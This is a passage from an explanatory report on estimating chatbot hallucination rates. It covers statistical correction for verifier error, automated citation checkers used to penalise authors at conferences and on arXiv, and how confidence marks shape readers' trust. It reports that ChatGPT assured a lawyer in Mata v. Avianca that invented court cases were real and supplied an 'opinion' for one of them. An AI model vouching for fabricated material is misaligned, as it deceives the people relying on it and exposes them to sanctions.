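where se and sp are the sensitivity and specificity, n is the number of claims checked automatically, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of unsupported and supported claims that people have labelled. Suppose Astra passes 70% of 10,000 claims. An interval that ignores its errors puts the hallucination rate between 29% and 31%. With the formula above, the interval runs from zero to about 14%. Nearly all of that width comes from the uncertainty in the sensitivity, so running Astra on another million claims would hardly narrow it.

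In simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, Lee and colleagues' 95% interval contained the true share about 95% of the time. The interval around the raw pass rate almost never did, except at a few values of the true share where the two kinds of error cancelled out.

In an example with the same error rates, Lee and colleagues need about 200 labelled items to get an interval narrower than 10 points. The example is favourable because its pass rate of 30% corrects to zero, and cutting off the impossible negative values makes the interval much narrower. If the pass rate were 60%, which corrects to 50%, the formula would require about 640 labels, split equally between the two kinds.

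An equal split is often wasteful. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling ten items of each kind first, estimating the error rates roughly, and then choosing

m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)].

For Astra, with a pass rate of 70%, that means about three supported claims for each unsupported one. The rule is an approximation for accurate verifiers, and the full formula would favour supported claims even more. It is easiest to follow with an existing labelled collection. In fresh output where 5% of claims are unsupported, someone would have to label about 200 claims to find ten unsupported ones.

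### Would it be better to count the labels?

Anyone who can get people to label claims could instead have them check a random sample and report the share that are unsupported. For a chatbot whose claims are 94% supported, about 83 labels would be enough to estimate that share to within five points. Correcting Astra's pass rate to the same precision would take about 760 claims that people had labelled as supported, however many verdicts Astra gave.

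Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected rate is better than the uncorrected one. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% even in the easiest case, when half the items are positive, and about 96% when 95% are positive. The case for the correction is therefore weakest for chatbots that seldom hallucinate. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

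Prediction-powered inference uses the two sources together. People label a random sample of the claims, and the verifier checks all of them. The estimate is

θ = L + λ × (P − P_L),

where L is the share of the labelled sample that people consider supported, P_L is the share of that sample that the verifier passes, and P is the share of all claims that it passes. Suppose L is 93%, P_L is 68% and P is 70%. The verifier's lower pass rate on the sample suggests that the sample happened to be slightly worse than the rest, so the estimate should be a little above 93%. The original method sets λ to 1, which gives 95%. A later version, PPI++, chooses λ to minimise the variance. For Astra and a chatbot like this one, λ would be about 0.15, giving 93.3%. PPI++ therefore relies almost entirely on the human labels when the verifier is weak.

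Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that both versions have lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction when people label a random part of the data. They also tested the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the votes as the labelled sample.

| Method | Average width of the 90% interval |
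|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 76 to 96 points |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 points |
| PPI++ and two equivalent methods | 27 to 30 points |

In some of these comparisons, an interval around the judge's raw rate never contained the true rate. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always did, but an interval 90 points wide is useless. Ten percent of the votes was only 41 to 49 labels, but by the usual formula those labels alone would have given an interval about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges predicted the votes so poorly that they seem to have added nothing.

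A better verifier does improve the estimate. Under Chen and colleagues' variance formula, an unlimited supply of Astra's verdicts would help as much as about 50% more labels if 60% of claims were supported, but only as much as about 10% more if 94% were. An operator with a very good chatbot might reasonably skip the verifier when estimating the rate and keep it for finding individual claims to fix.

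### When the labels come from somewhere else

Prediction-powered inference needs labels from the same stream of claims whose support rate is being estimated. On the 495 test claims, Astra's pass rate was 10 points below the true share of supported claims. If a new chatbot had a pass rate of 70%, adding those 10 points would give an estimate of 80%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would give 94%, because it accounts for the gap growing as the share of supported claims rises. Lee and colleagues confirmed the Rogan-Gladen correction's advantage in simulations where only the share of supported claims changed.

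The advantage disappears if the error rates change as well. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) reports that an automatic detector missed 1.1% of one type of hallucination but 46.6% of another, which involved the size of financial figures. If the mix of these two types shifted, the detector's specificity would change even if the detector stayed the same.

Labelling a disproportionate share of difficult claims can also distort the result unless the analysis corrects for it. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts checked 100 claims for missed hallucinations. An automated judge had disputed 11 of those 100, but less than 4% of all the claims. Treating the 100 as a simple random sample would have overstated the miss rate about threefold, so the paper weights disputed and undisputed claims by their true shares.

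### Comparing two models

Many people who read hallucination rates want to know which model is better. To save money, a developer might measure a verifier's error rates on one model's output and use them to correct the rates for both. The estimated difference is then

(p_A − p_B) / J,

where p_A and p_B are the pass rates for models A and B. This works only if the verifier treats the two models' output alike. Suppose both models' claims are 95% supported, but Astra passes 73.4% of A's supported claims and 70.4% of B's, perhaps because B paraphrases more freely. Using A's error rates for both would give hallucination rates of 5% for A and 9.8% for B.

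In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a much larger error in real data. Two small open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered multiple-choice questions. The judge, Mistral Large, saw their reasoning but not their final choice, and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. On biology questions, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, but the judge passed 98.8% of Qwen's right answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's.

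| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen in biology, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen with Qwen's error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with each model's own labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction more than doubled a lead that was already in the wrong direction. PPI++ got the direction right, but its interval still didn't contain the true value.

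Fiedler recommends comparing the judge's J for the two models before applying the same correction to both. In biology this would have prevented the mistake, since J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. In mathematics the two values of J were not clearly different, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, when the models were within half a point of each other. A clear difference in J is a good reason not to share a correction, though finding no clear difference is weak evidence that sharing is safe.

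The same thing could easily happen to document verifiers. On RAGTruth, pplx's accuracy depended heavily on which model had written the answer, with a J of 0.70 for Llama 2 models and 0.08 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the same correction were applied to pplx's verdicts for all these models, the resulting ranking of the models would be nearly meaningless.

### A judge that reported no defects

No correction can help if the verifier never rejects anything. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an automated judge for a Singapore coffee brand's ordering assistant. The assistant takes orders over several turns, and its defects include adding phantom items to the cart and mishandling a customer's confirmation. In one batch of test conversations, human reviewers found nine recurring kinds of defect, of which the system's automated gate had caught two. Its catch rate over several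 batches was about 18%.

In another batch of 100 conversations, the gate reported no failures, while reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Counting a conversation without defects as the positive class, the pass rate was 100%. With a specificity of 0.2, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives

(1 + 0.2 − 1) / (sensitivity + 0.2 − 1),

which is 100% if the sensitivity is 1 and more than 100% if it is lower. The correction therefore reports no defects, however many there are. By contrast, a gate that rejected 10% of conversations, caught a fifth of the defective ones and raised no false alarms would imply that half were defective. Zhang and colleagues present such figures only as illustrations, because they measured the share of defect types caught, not the share of defective conversations, and did not measure false alarms at all.

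The judge had detected many of the problems. In 220 conversations it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about confirmations or the cart. But its scoring form had no category for such defects, so it filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The gate did not use these scores anyway, and failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The reported defect rate would therefore have stayed at zero even with a better model, though it might have risen if the notes had been connected to the gate.

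The human counts were probably too low as well. When two people independently labelled 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and both flagged 8 of the same conversations. The test conversations also included more hard cases than ordinary customers would produce, so the gate might catch a larger share of defects in normal use.

### What a published rate should state

A reader can interpret a hallucination rate only if the publisher gives the following details, most of which are also in Fiedler's checklist for reports of this kind:

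- **The definition and the unit.** "Unsupported by the source" and "false" are different rates, and so are rates per claim and per answer. If 5% of claims are unsupported and each answer contains ten, about 40% of answers contain at least one, assuming the errors are independent.
- **The verifier and the raw result.** This includes the version, the prompt, the evidence it received, the share of claims it passed and the share it declined to judge.
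- **The verifier's sensitivity and specificity, with intervals.** The publisher should say how many claims people labelled, how it chose them and whether they came from the same chatbot.
- **The corrected rate and the method.** The interval should include the uncertainty from the labels as well as from the number of claims checked.
- **Separate error rates for each model, if the report compares models.** If the verifier does much worse on one of them, the publisher should not rank them by its verdicts.

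A good statement can still be short: "People checked 400 randomly chosen claims from October and found that the cited documents did not support 24 of them. We estimate a rate of 6% per claim, with a 95% interval of 4% to 8%. Our verifier rejected 30% of all 10,000 claims that month, and most of those rejections were mistakes."

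## What happened when citation checkers were used to judge authors?

Correcting an average for a verifier's known errors doesn't help a person who is accused because of a single wrong verdict. Researchers began to face this risk in late 2025 and 2026, when scientific conferences and the preprint server arXiv started to penalise authors whose bibliographies listed works that don't exist. They used automated citation checkers to find these references. In this section, a positive is a reference flagged as fake, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine references that a checker flags.

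### From a company's scan to suspensions

GPTZero, a company known for detecting AI-written text, also sells a citation checker. In December 2025 it scanned 300 papers under review at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, by Esau, Shmatko and colleagues, reports that the checker flagged 90 papers for citing at least one work that seemed not to exist online. People then confirmed a fake reference in 50 of them. Three to five expert reviewers had already read each of those 50 papers, and most had missed the problem.

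In January 2026, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, reported on 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, another leading conference. It listed 100 references, each checked by a human expert, from just over 50 papers. Some were obviously invented, with authors called "Firstname Lastname". Others gave a real paper the wrong authors. One research team replied that it had made a mistake in generating an entry, and supplied the paper it had meant to cite.

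GPTZero could not punish anyone, but it named the papers, and NeurIPS considers hallucinated citations grounds for rejection. The scan also promoted the company's new product, as The Decoder pointed out. The NeurIPS board told Goldman that hallucinated citations don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content (*NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, 2026). An author might have given a language model a partial description of a real source and asked it for a formatted entry.

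ICLR had already declared hallucinated references a violation of its code of ethics, and its organisers searched for them with software they chose. In their retrospective, ICLR's program chairs say the system looked up each reference in several databases and on the web, and had a "significant false positive rate". Area chairs, who each oversee a group of submissions, reviewed the flagged references, and the program chairs then checked them all again, so at least three people examined every flagged paper. The program chairs rejected each paper with a confirmed fake reference without completing its review, and allowed authors to appeal. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) later collected 807 fake references from 647 of the rejected submissions. Those 647 were about 3% of the 19,525 papers submitted.

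ACL, a conference on language technology, checked references after it had accepted papers for its 2026 meeting. Software flagged references in the final versions, and senior members of the program committee reviewed every flag. ACL then rejected more than 100 of the accepted papers. It later said that these papers must go through the normal resubmission process, so authors could not regain their place by correcting the reference.

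EMNLP, a related conference, went further for 2026. GPTZero announced that its checker would screen every reference in every submission, and that senior committee members would review the references it flagged. A paper with any "unverifiable" reference may face rejection, and all its authors may lose the right to submit to EMNLP in 2026 and 2027. GPTZero warns that many archival documents and unpublished works have no online match, so a real reference could also count as "unverifiable", depending on how the committee applies the word.

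arXiv has the most far-reaching penalty. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. His examples, quoted by 404 Media, include hallucinated references and a chatbot's leftover remarks to the user. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will take them. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described slightly milder terms to CERN Courier (2026), saying that this requirement applies in a number of cases and typically ends after three such papers. arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and readers' complaints. A section chair must confirm the evidence, according to The Next Web, and authors can appeal.

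All of these policies require a person to confirm a fake before anyone is penalised. The software determines which papers people examine, and therefore how much work they have and which fakes they never see.

### How often checkers flag genuine references

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five freely available checkers on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had verified the references by hand and found 71 sound and 33 with problems, such as wrong titles, mismatched authors and DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications) that led nowhere.

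| Checker | Problem references flagged | Problem references missed | Sound references flagged | Sound references accepted | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 2 | 34 | 37 | 48% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 15 | 20 | 51 | 47% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 4 | 28 | 43 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 9 | 53 | 18 | 31% |
| RefChecker | 32 | 1 | 36 | 35 | 47% |

CheckIfExist found nearly all the problem references but also flagged almost half of the sound ones. Hallucinator's flags were the most informative, but a flag multiplied the odds of a problem by only about 2.2. HalRef flagged 73% of the problem references and 75% of the sound ones, so its flags were useless on this test. The documents may not have suited HalRef, which David Jurgens designed for papers in ACL's two-column format. Jurgens was also one of ACL's program chairs in 2026, but ACL didn't name the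 system it used in its statement.

The results show that high false-alarm rates can occur, but are poor estimates of the rates a conference should expect. The three documents are not a representative sample, and one of them supplied 65 of the 104 references and 26 of the 33 problems. A layout that confuses a checker can also cause many false alarms at once, so the 71 sound references amount to far fewer than 71 independent tests.

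GPTZero told Goldman that its tool is more than 99% accurate. In its posts about the two scans, the company makes the narrower claim that the tool catches 99 of 100 flawed citations. It adds that the false positive rate "is higher" than the rate of misses, but doesn't say by how much. Accuracy is also an unhelpful measure when fakes are rare. If 0.39% of references are fake, a program that never flags anything is 99.6% accurate.

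*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested GPTZero, several language models and its own checker on references from real manuscripts. The paper counted a reference as genuine only if all its main details matched a scholarly record.

| Checker | Fake references flagged (of 467) | Genuine references flagged (of 2,889) |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 338 (72%) | 1,358 (47%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 366 (78%) | 1,379 (48%) |
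| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 349 (75%) | 756 (26%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 351 (75%) | 412 (14%) |
| CiteAudit | 444 (95%) | 149 (5%) |

GPTZero's overall accuracy here was 56%. On a second set, in which the fakes were deliberately altered references, it again caught 72% of fakes but flagged only 17% of genuine references. GPT-5.2's false-alarm rate varied even more, from zero on the second set to 48% on real manuscripts. A low false-alarm rate on tidy test data is therefore weak evidence that a checker will rarely flag genuine references in real bibliographies.

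Li and colleagues also tested GPTZero, on altered references in PDF files. It caught 67% of the fakes and flagged 37% of the genuine references. Both research groups were promoting their own checkers, and they count as fake some errors that GPTZero deliberately excludes, such as a wrong year on an otherwise correct entry. That difference could explain some of the misses, but not the false alarms. CiteAudit's results have changed since The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* described an earlier version of the paper, in which the system caught all 467 fakes and flagged 100 genuine references.

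However, a false-alarm rate of 47% is hard to reconcile with GPTZero's scan of ICLR papers. The checker flagged 40 of the 250 papers in which people confirmed no fake. If each paper had about 40 references, the checker wrongly flagged about 0.4% of genuine references. At a rate of 47%, it would have flagged practically every paper. Perhaps the company counted only references that the checker could not find at all, while the researchers counted any warning. A conference that buys the tool should find out which of these counts as a flag. The scan doesn't show how many fakes the checker missed, because the company reported no human check of the 210 unflagged papers.

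Some tests can't measure false alarms because they include only fake references. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) evaluates a checker on the 100 fakes from GPTZero's NeurIPS list, so a program that flagged every reference would get a perfect score.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) is the most detailed comparison, with 2,526 references and 14 kinds of error. Its main test covered a simple DOI lookup and twelve language models working from memory, with false-alarm rates from 4% to 70%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two best models overall, caught 92% of the fake references and flagged 16% of the genuine ones. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, though the models' ranking stayed roughly the same.

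Kim and colleagues got their best results from a two-stage system. A rule-based program settles the clear cases, and a language model with search tools examines the rest. With Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, the system caught 99% of fake references and flagged 3.7% of genuine ones. The researchers treat this result as an upper bound because they developed the rule-based program alongside the benchmark.

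### What a flag means when fakes are rare

These rates have to be combined with the share of references that are fake, and estimates of that share vary widely. In one of two large audits described by Badalova and Mayr, Zhao and colleagues measured how much the share of titles missing from scholarly databases had risen since language models came into use. They estimated that in 2025, 0.39% of references on arXiv were hallucinated, compared with 0.21% on the biology server bioRxiv, 0.27% in the medical archive PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, another preprint server.

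Topaz and colleagues, in *The Lancet*, used a stricter test for biomedical papers. They looked for references whose DOI or PubMed number did not match the cited work and whose title was in no major database. Among about 97 million references, they found 4,046, or 0.004%. The share of papers with such references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Most of the gap between 0.27% and 0.004% probably comes from the two audits' different definitions and methods, though they also cover different years. If ICLR submissions averaged 40 references each, the 807 fakes that Li and colleagues collected there would be about 0.1% of all references.

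If the arXiv estimate of 0.39% is right, 390 of every 100,000 references are fake and 99,610 are genuine. A checker that is right 99% of the time on both kinds flags 386 fakes and 996 genuine references, so only 28% of its flags are right. The table shows the same calculation, Bayes' rule, using the checkers' rates from the tests above. It covers both 0.39% and 2% fake references, the latter being the rate that Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference.

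| Checker | Fakes flagged | Genuine references flagged | Flags that are right if 0.39% are fake | Flags that are right if 2% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical checker, 99% right on both | 99% | 1% | 28% | 67% |
| Two-stage system of Kim and colleagues | 99% | 3.7% | 9% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 2% | 10% |
| CheckIfExist, on three documents | 94% | 48% | 0.8% | 4% |
| GPTZero, as tested by Shi and colleagues | 72% | 47% | 0.6% | 3% |

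When 0.39% of references are fake, 95% of a checker's flags will be right only if it flags no more than about one in 5,000 genuine references. None of the tests comes close to showing a rate that low.

The risk to an author grows with the length of the bibliography. If a checker flags 1% of genuine references, a sound paper with 40 references has a chance of

1 − 0.99^40 = 0.33

of getting at least one flag. For a conference the size of ICLR, that would mean about 6,500 flagged papers even if nobody had cited a fake. The calculation assumes that false alarms are independent. In practice they tend to cluster in papers with unusual layouts or sources, so fewer papers would get a flag, but some of those would get several. An organiser who treats several flags in one paper as proof of misconduct could be looking at a single formatting problem.

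Careful human review can correct most of this. If 28% of flags are right to begin with, and a reviewer judges 95% of fakes and 95% of genuine references correctly, 88% of the flags the reviewer confirms will be right and the other 12% will be genuine references. A second reviewer with independent errors would raise the 88% to over 99%. But two people who search for the same title in the same database will miss the same obscure book, so the second reviewer should look somewhere else. ICLR's use of at least three people per paper took a lot of work, but it does not seem excessive given these figures.

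### Why genuine references get flagged

The first source of error is reading the reference. A checker has to find the bibliography in a PDF, separate the entries and work out which words are the title and which are names. Li and colleagues tested Hallucinator on both PDF files and BibTeX, a format that labels each field. Hallucinator flagged 99 of 579 genuine references (17%) from PDFs but 31 of 1,023 (3%) from BibTeX. Their own system's false-alarm rate was 7% from PDFs and 3% from BibTeX. Conferences could probably avoid many false alarms by asking authors to upload the bibliography as a BibTeX file.

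Gaps in the databases are another cause, since real papers are often missing from one or more of them. Kim and colleagues found that language models with access to several databases tended to flag a reference as soon as one search failed. For Sonnet 4.6, this more than tripled the false-alarm rate. The researchers recommend flagging a reference only if every source lacks it or a record contradicts it, and sending other doubtful cases to a person without calling them fake.

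Checkers are especially likely to wrongly flag new papers, because databases take time to add them and language models have no record of work published after their training. GPT-5.1, used without search, flagged 41% of genuine references from 2021 to 2023 and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025. Newer models than those tested now exist, but any model used without search will eventually have the same problem.

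Finally, two correct descriptions of a work can differ. An author may appear as "Kate" in one place and "Katherine" in another. A preprint and its published version may have different years. ICLR's system flagged a paper with a non-English title because the submission's authors had translated the title into English. Blog posts and software repositories often have no bibliographic record. These false flags probably fall most heavily on researchers who cite work in other languages, archives or small journals, or work by authors whose names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet.

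### A reference can exist and still be wrong

A clean result is also limited evidence, because a match shows only that the cited work exists. If a paper states that coffee prevents dementia and cites a real study that found no effect, the reference still passes the check. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, warns that such citations remain a problem.

Screening could make it harder to notice when authors haven't read their sources. GPTZero recommends its checker to authors as well as to conferences. An author who runs it before submitting can replace each flagged reference with a real paper on a similar subject without reading that paper. The bibliography then passes, though the citations may be no better than before. As more authors do this, a clean check becomes weaker evidence that they have read their sources.

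### Should a fake reference cost an author a year?

Supporters of strict penalties argue that a fake reference reveals how the authors worked. Dietterich argues that if they did not check what a language model wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper". In *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (Grove, 2026), David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University, similarly argues that references are easy to check, so authors who neglect them may have neglected their data too. Stephen Vainker, an independent researcher, told Grove that fake references often indicate that a language model wrote much of the paper, which is otherwise hard to prove. He considers a one-year ban the minimum.

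Fake references also harm other people. ACL warns that they spread through the literature, and later authors may copy one, assuming someone has checked it. Sigurðsson says the rising number of doubtful submissions is straining arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators. An author can look up 40 references in an hour or two, while a moderator would have to do the same for thousands of papers. It seems fair to give that work to the author, who benefits from publication.

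Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, compares a hallucinated reference to driving slightly over the speed limit. He told Grove that mistakes get in as co-authors pass a paper back and forth many times. He thinks it is much worse to cite a real source for something it does not say. Sholto David, who investigates research misconduct, finds arXiv's policy reasonable at first glance but worries that penalties linked to retractions would discourage universities from retracting bad work. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* reports doubts that arXiv can apply its ban consistently. If arXiv catches only a few offenders, they will face a heavy penalty for something many others did unnoticed.

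The argument from carelessness is convincing for some fakes but not others. If a reference names "Firstname Lastname" as the author of a paper that nobody wrote, the people citing it can't have read it. If it names a real paper but garbles the list of authors, someone may have read the paper and then used a language model to format the entry, as the NeurIPS board suggested. Kim and colleagues found that checkers rank differently depending on whether such entries count as hallucinations, and that conferences have not agreed on whether they should. Li and colleagues caution against treating any bibliographic error as evidence of intentional misconduct.

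A venue could therefore ask for a correction when the cited work exists, reject the paper when it doesn't, and ban only authors who repeatedly cite nonexistent works. The British Educational Research Association already lets editors decide based on how serious the errors are. When its publisher's software alerts them to suspect references, they may reject the article or ask the author to correct it.

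Joint penalties are harder to defend. Rejecting a paper unavoidably affects everyone who worked on it, but a ban also blocks a co-author's unrelated work. arXiv holds co-authors jointly responsible if they consented to the paper, so a statistician who never saw the bibliography could be held responsible for it. It makes an exception for collaborations with thousands of members, which it expects to identify and sanction whoever was responsible, but a team of five could do that too.

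Whatever the penalty, organisers can ask authors for the cited work before deciding. An author who has read an obscure report can usually send a copy or say which library holds it. ICLR and arXiv allow appeals, but only after the decision, when a conference's deadline may have passed. Giving authors a few days to respond would take little effort and settle many false alarms. If an author can't produce the source, that is better evidence than the checker's flag.

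## How do people respond to confidence scores and verification marks?

Lawyers, like researchers, have cited works that a chatbot invented. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury suit against an airline, the passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, cited several court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, and it said yes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing* reports that when he asked it to show him the court's opinion, it answered "Certainly!"

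Schwartz had better evidence than the chatbot's word. Judge Castel (2023) records in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that Schwartz had looked for the full decision elsewhere and failed to find it. He supposed it was unpublished or hard to access, and testified, "I just never thought it could be made up." The text from ChatGPT should also have worried him, since the claim began as a suit over one man's death and turned into a different man's complaint about an overbooked flight. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without reading any of the cases because he had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years. The court fined the lawyers $5,000, largely for standing by the cases after the airline and the court questioned them.

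Schwartz's mistake is an example of automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions and discount contrary information, even when that information is correct. People make errors of commission when they follow a wrong verdict, for example by repeating an unsupported claim because it has a tick beside it. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a reader who checks only the highlighted sentences in a summary will miss any bad ones the verifier passed. People also defer to other people in this way, as LoDuca did when he signed.

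### People ignore good advice too

In many tasks, people reject correct advice more often than they accept wrong advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and judging news headlines. When an AI system correctly disagreed with someone, the person switched to its answer in only 34% of cases. When it wrongly disagreed, the person kept the right answer in 80% of cases. The AI correctly disagreed in 21% of all cases and wrongly disagreed in 13%, so people wrongly rejected its advice in about 14% of all cases and wrongly followed it in about 3%.

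These people had opinions of their own, so they probably deferred less than someone with no opinion would, such as a person asking a chatbot about the dose of an unfamiliar drug.

Berger and colleagues recommend having a person and the AI judge each case separately, with a second person to settle disagreements. They simulated this by pairing judgements that people had made without advice. The method was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, but needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. On cases that the AI got wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than showing the advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. The method suits an organisation that wants the most correct decisions, but not one that employs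 people mainly to catch the AI's errors.

Part of the idea is easy to adopt. If a conference sends its reviewers only the references that software has flagged, they know the software's verdict before they start. The conference could mix in some unflagged references and not tell the reviewers which are which.

### What readers take a percentage to mean

A reader who sees "85% confident" beside an answer has to guess what the number measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight regular users of AI tools, all under 30, and showed them several designs for displaying confidence. The users disagreed about what a percentage meant, and some changed their interpretation during the interview. The table shows four of their interpretations applied to an answer with 20 statements.

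| What "85% confident" might mean | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being correct | There is a 15% chance that something is wrong |
| 85% of the answer is accurate | Three statements are wrong |
| 85% of the answer comes from the cited source | Three statements come from elsewhere and may be true or false |
| The system has already checked the answer | The reader has nothing left to check |

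One interviewee said of a very confident answer, "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that."

The confusion is understandable, because scores in real products differ in the same ways. Vectara's score is a probability for a whole summary, while a FActScore-style figure is a share of statements. People who believe the system has checked the answer are partly right when the score comes from a verifier, but about one in seven claims with a calibrated score of 0.85 is still unsupported.

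Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who use chatbots at least monthly. Of these, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health advice. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer, and looking for more information online was the most common. Only 39 people said they never check answers. People may check less than they say, since one interviewee who said she would click on a source added that she probably wouldn't if she was in a rush.

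A follow-up experiment with 5,151 people tested how marks affect readers' opinions. Each person saw one screenshot in which a chatbot answered a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of labetalol five times too high. The screenshot either had no indicator or showed a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

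In one experiment, people rated the accuracy of answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers had marked answers as high-confidence or low-confidence without regard to whether they were right. Answers marked high-confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked low-confidence averaged 3.62. Correct and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62 respectively, so the marks affected ratings as much as correctness did. There was no sign that the marks had less effect on wrong answers.

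Both effects were small, about 0.15 points, and the type of indicator mattered even less. People trusted answers with confidence labels or source icons slightly more than answers with percentages, but this difference was no longer clear once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right. Trust then depended almost entirely on correctness. This is only mildly reassuring, because in ordinary use people act on an answer before they learn whether it was right, and many never learn.

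Participants in the experiment gave opinions about a picture and made no decisions. Someone about to take a drug might check the dose more carefully, or might treat a high-confidence mark as a reason to stop checking. People rated the medical answers as less accurate, but the effect of a high-confidence mark on those ratings did not differ clearly between topics, although Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence marks have less influence on medical questions.

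### Highlighting doubtful sentences

Highlights tell a reader where to look, and in one small experiment they helped people to get the facts right. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, had 12 people use a chatbot's answers about fictional companies to answer multiple-choice questions. The participants could open the source documents, and had five minutes for each set of three questions. The researchers had deliberately put errors into 63 of the 100 answers. Each participant used four versions of the display:

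| Display | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| One colour for all doubtful sentences | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colours with short explanations | 86.9% |

The evidence that highlights helped is strong, because each person completed 80 sets of questions, 20 with each display. The differences between the three highlighted displays are less certain. Adding explanations had no measurable benefit, but the confidence interval for accuracy with explanations is wide, from about 82% to 91%.

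The participants rated displays with more information as more useful, and ranked the explanations highest. They opened the source documents about 9 times per 20 sets of questions with explanations, compared with about 12 with colours alone. The evidence for that difference is weak, but several people wrote that the explanations saved them effort or let them answer immediately. A company that chose a display by asking its customers would probably choose the explanations, and might not notice if customers had stopped opening the documents.

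The highlights came from an unusually good detector. OpenAI's GPT-5 flagged all 104 of the bad sentences in the test material and only 19 of the 501 good ones. GPT-5 had also written the material, which may have made the errors easier for it to find. Participants in the main experiment therefore had almost no unhighlighted errors to overlook.

To test the effect of wrong highlights, Kamei and colleagues then gave the same people 20 more sets of questions and reversed the labels in half of them. Accuracy was 90.0% with normal labels and 78.6% with reversed ones, close to the 78.1% without highlights. This suggests that wrong highlights cancelled the benefit but did no further harm. But the questions were different from the earlier ones, and everyone did this part last, when they may have been tired or had more practice.

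### Source passages and model explanations

In March 2026, Irons, Cooper and colleagues compared a model's explanations with the source's words. They asked 162 people to judge 15 short answers that a model had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search had matched to the answer, and the third saw a language model's explanation. The last two columns of the table follow from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

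| Shown to the reader | Seconds per correct judgement | Judgements that were right | Answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 91% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 84% | 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 98% | 60% |

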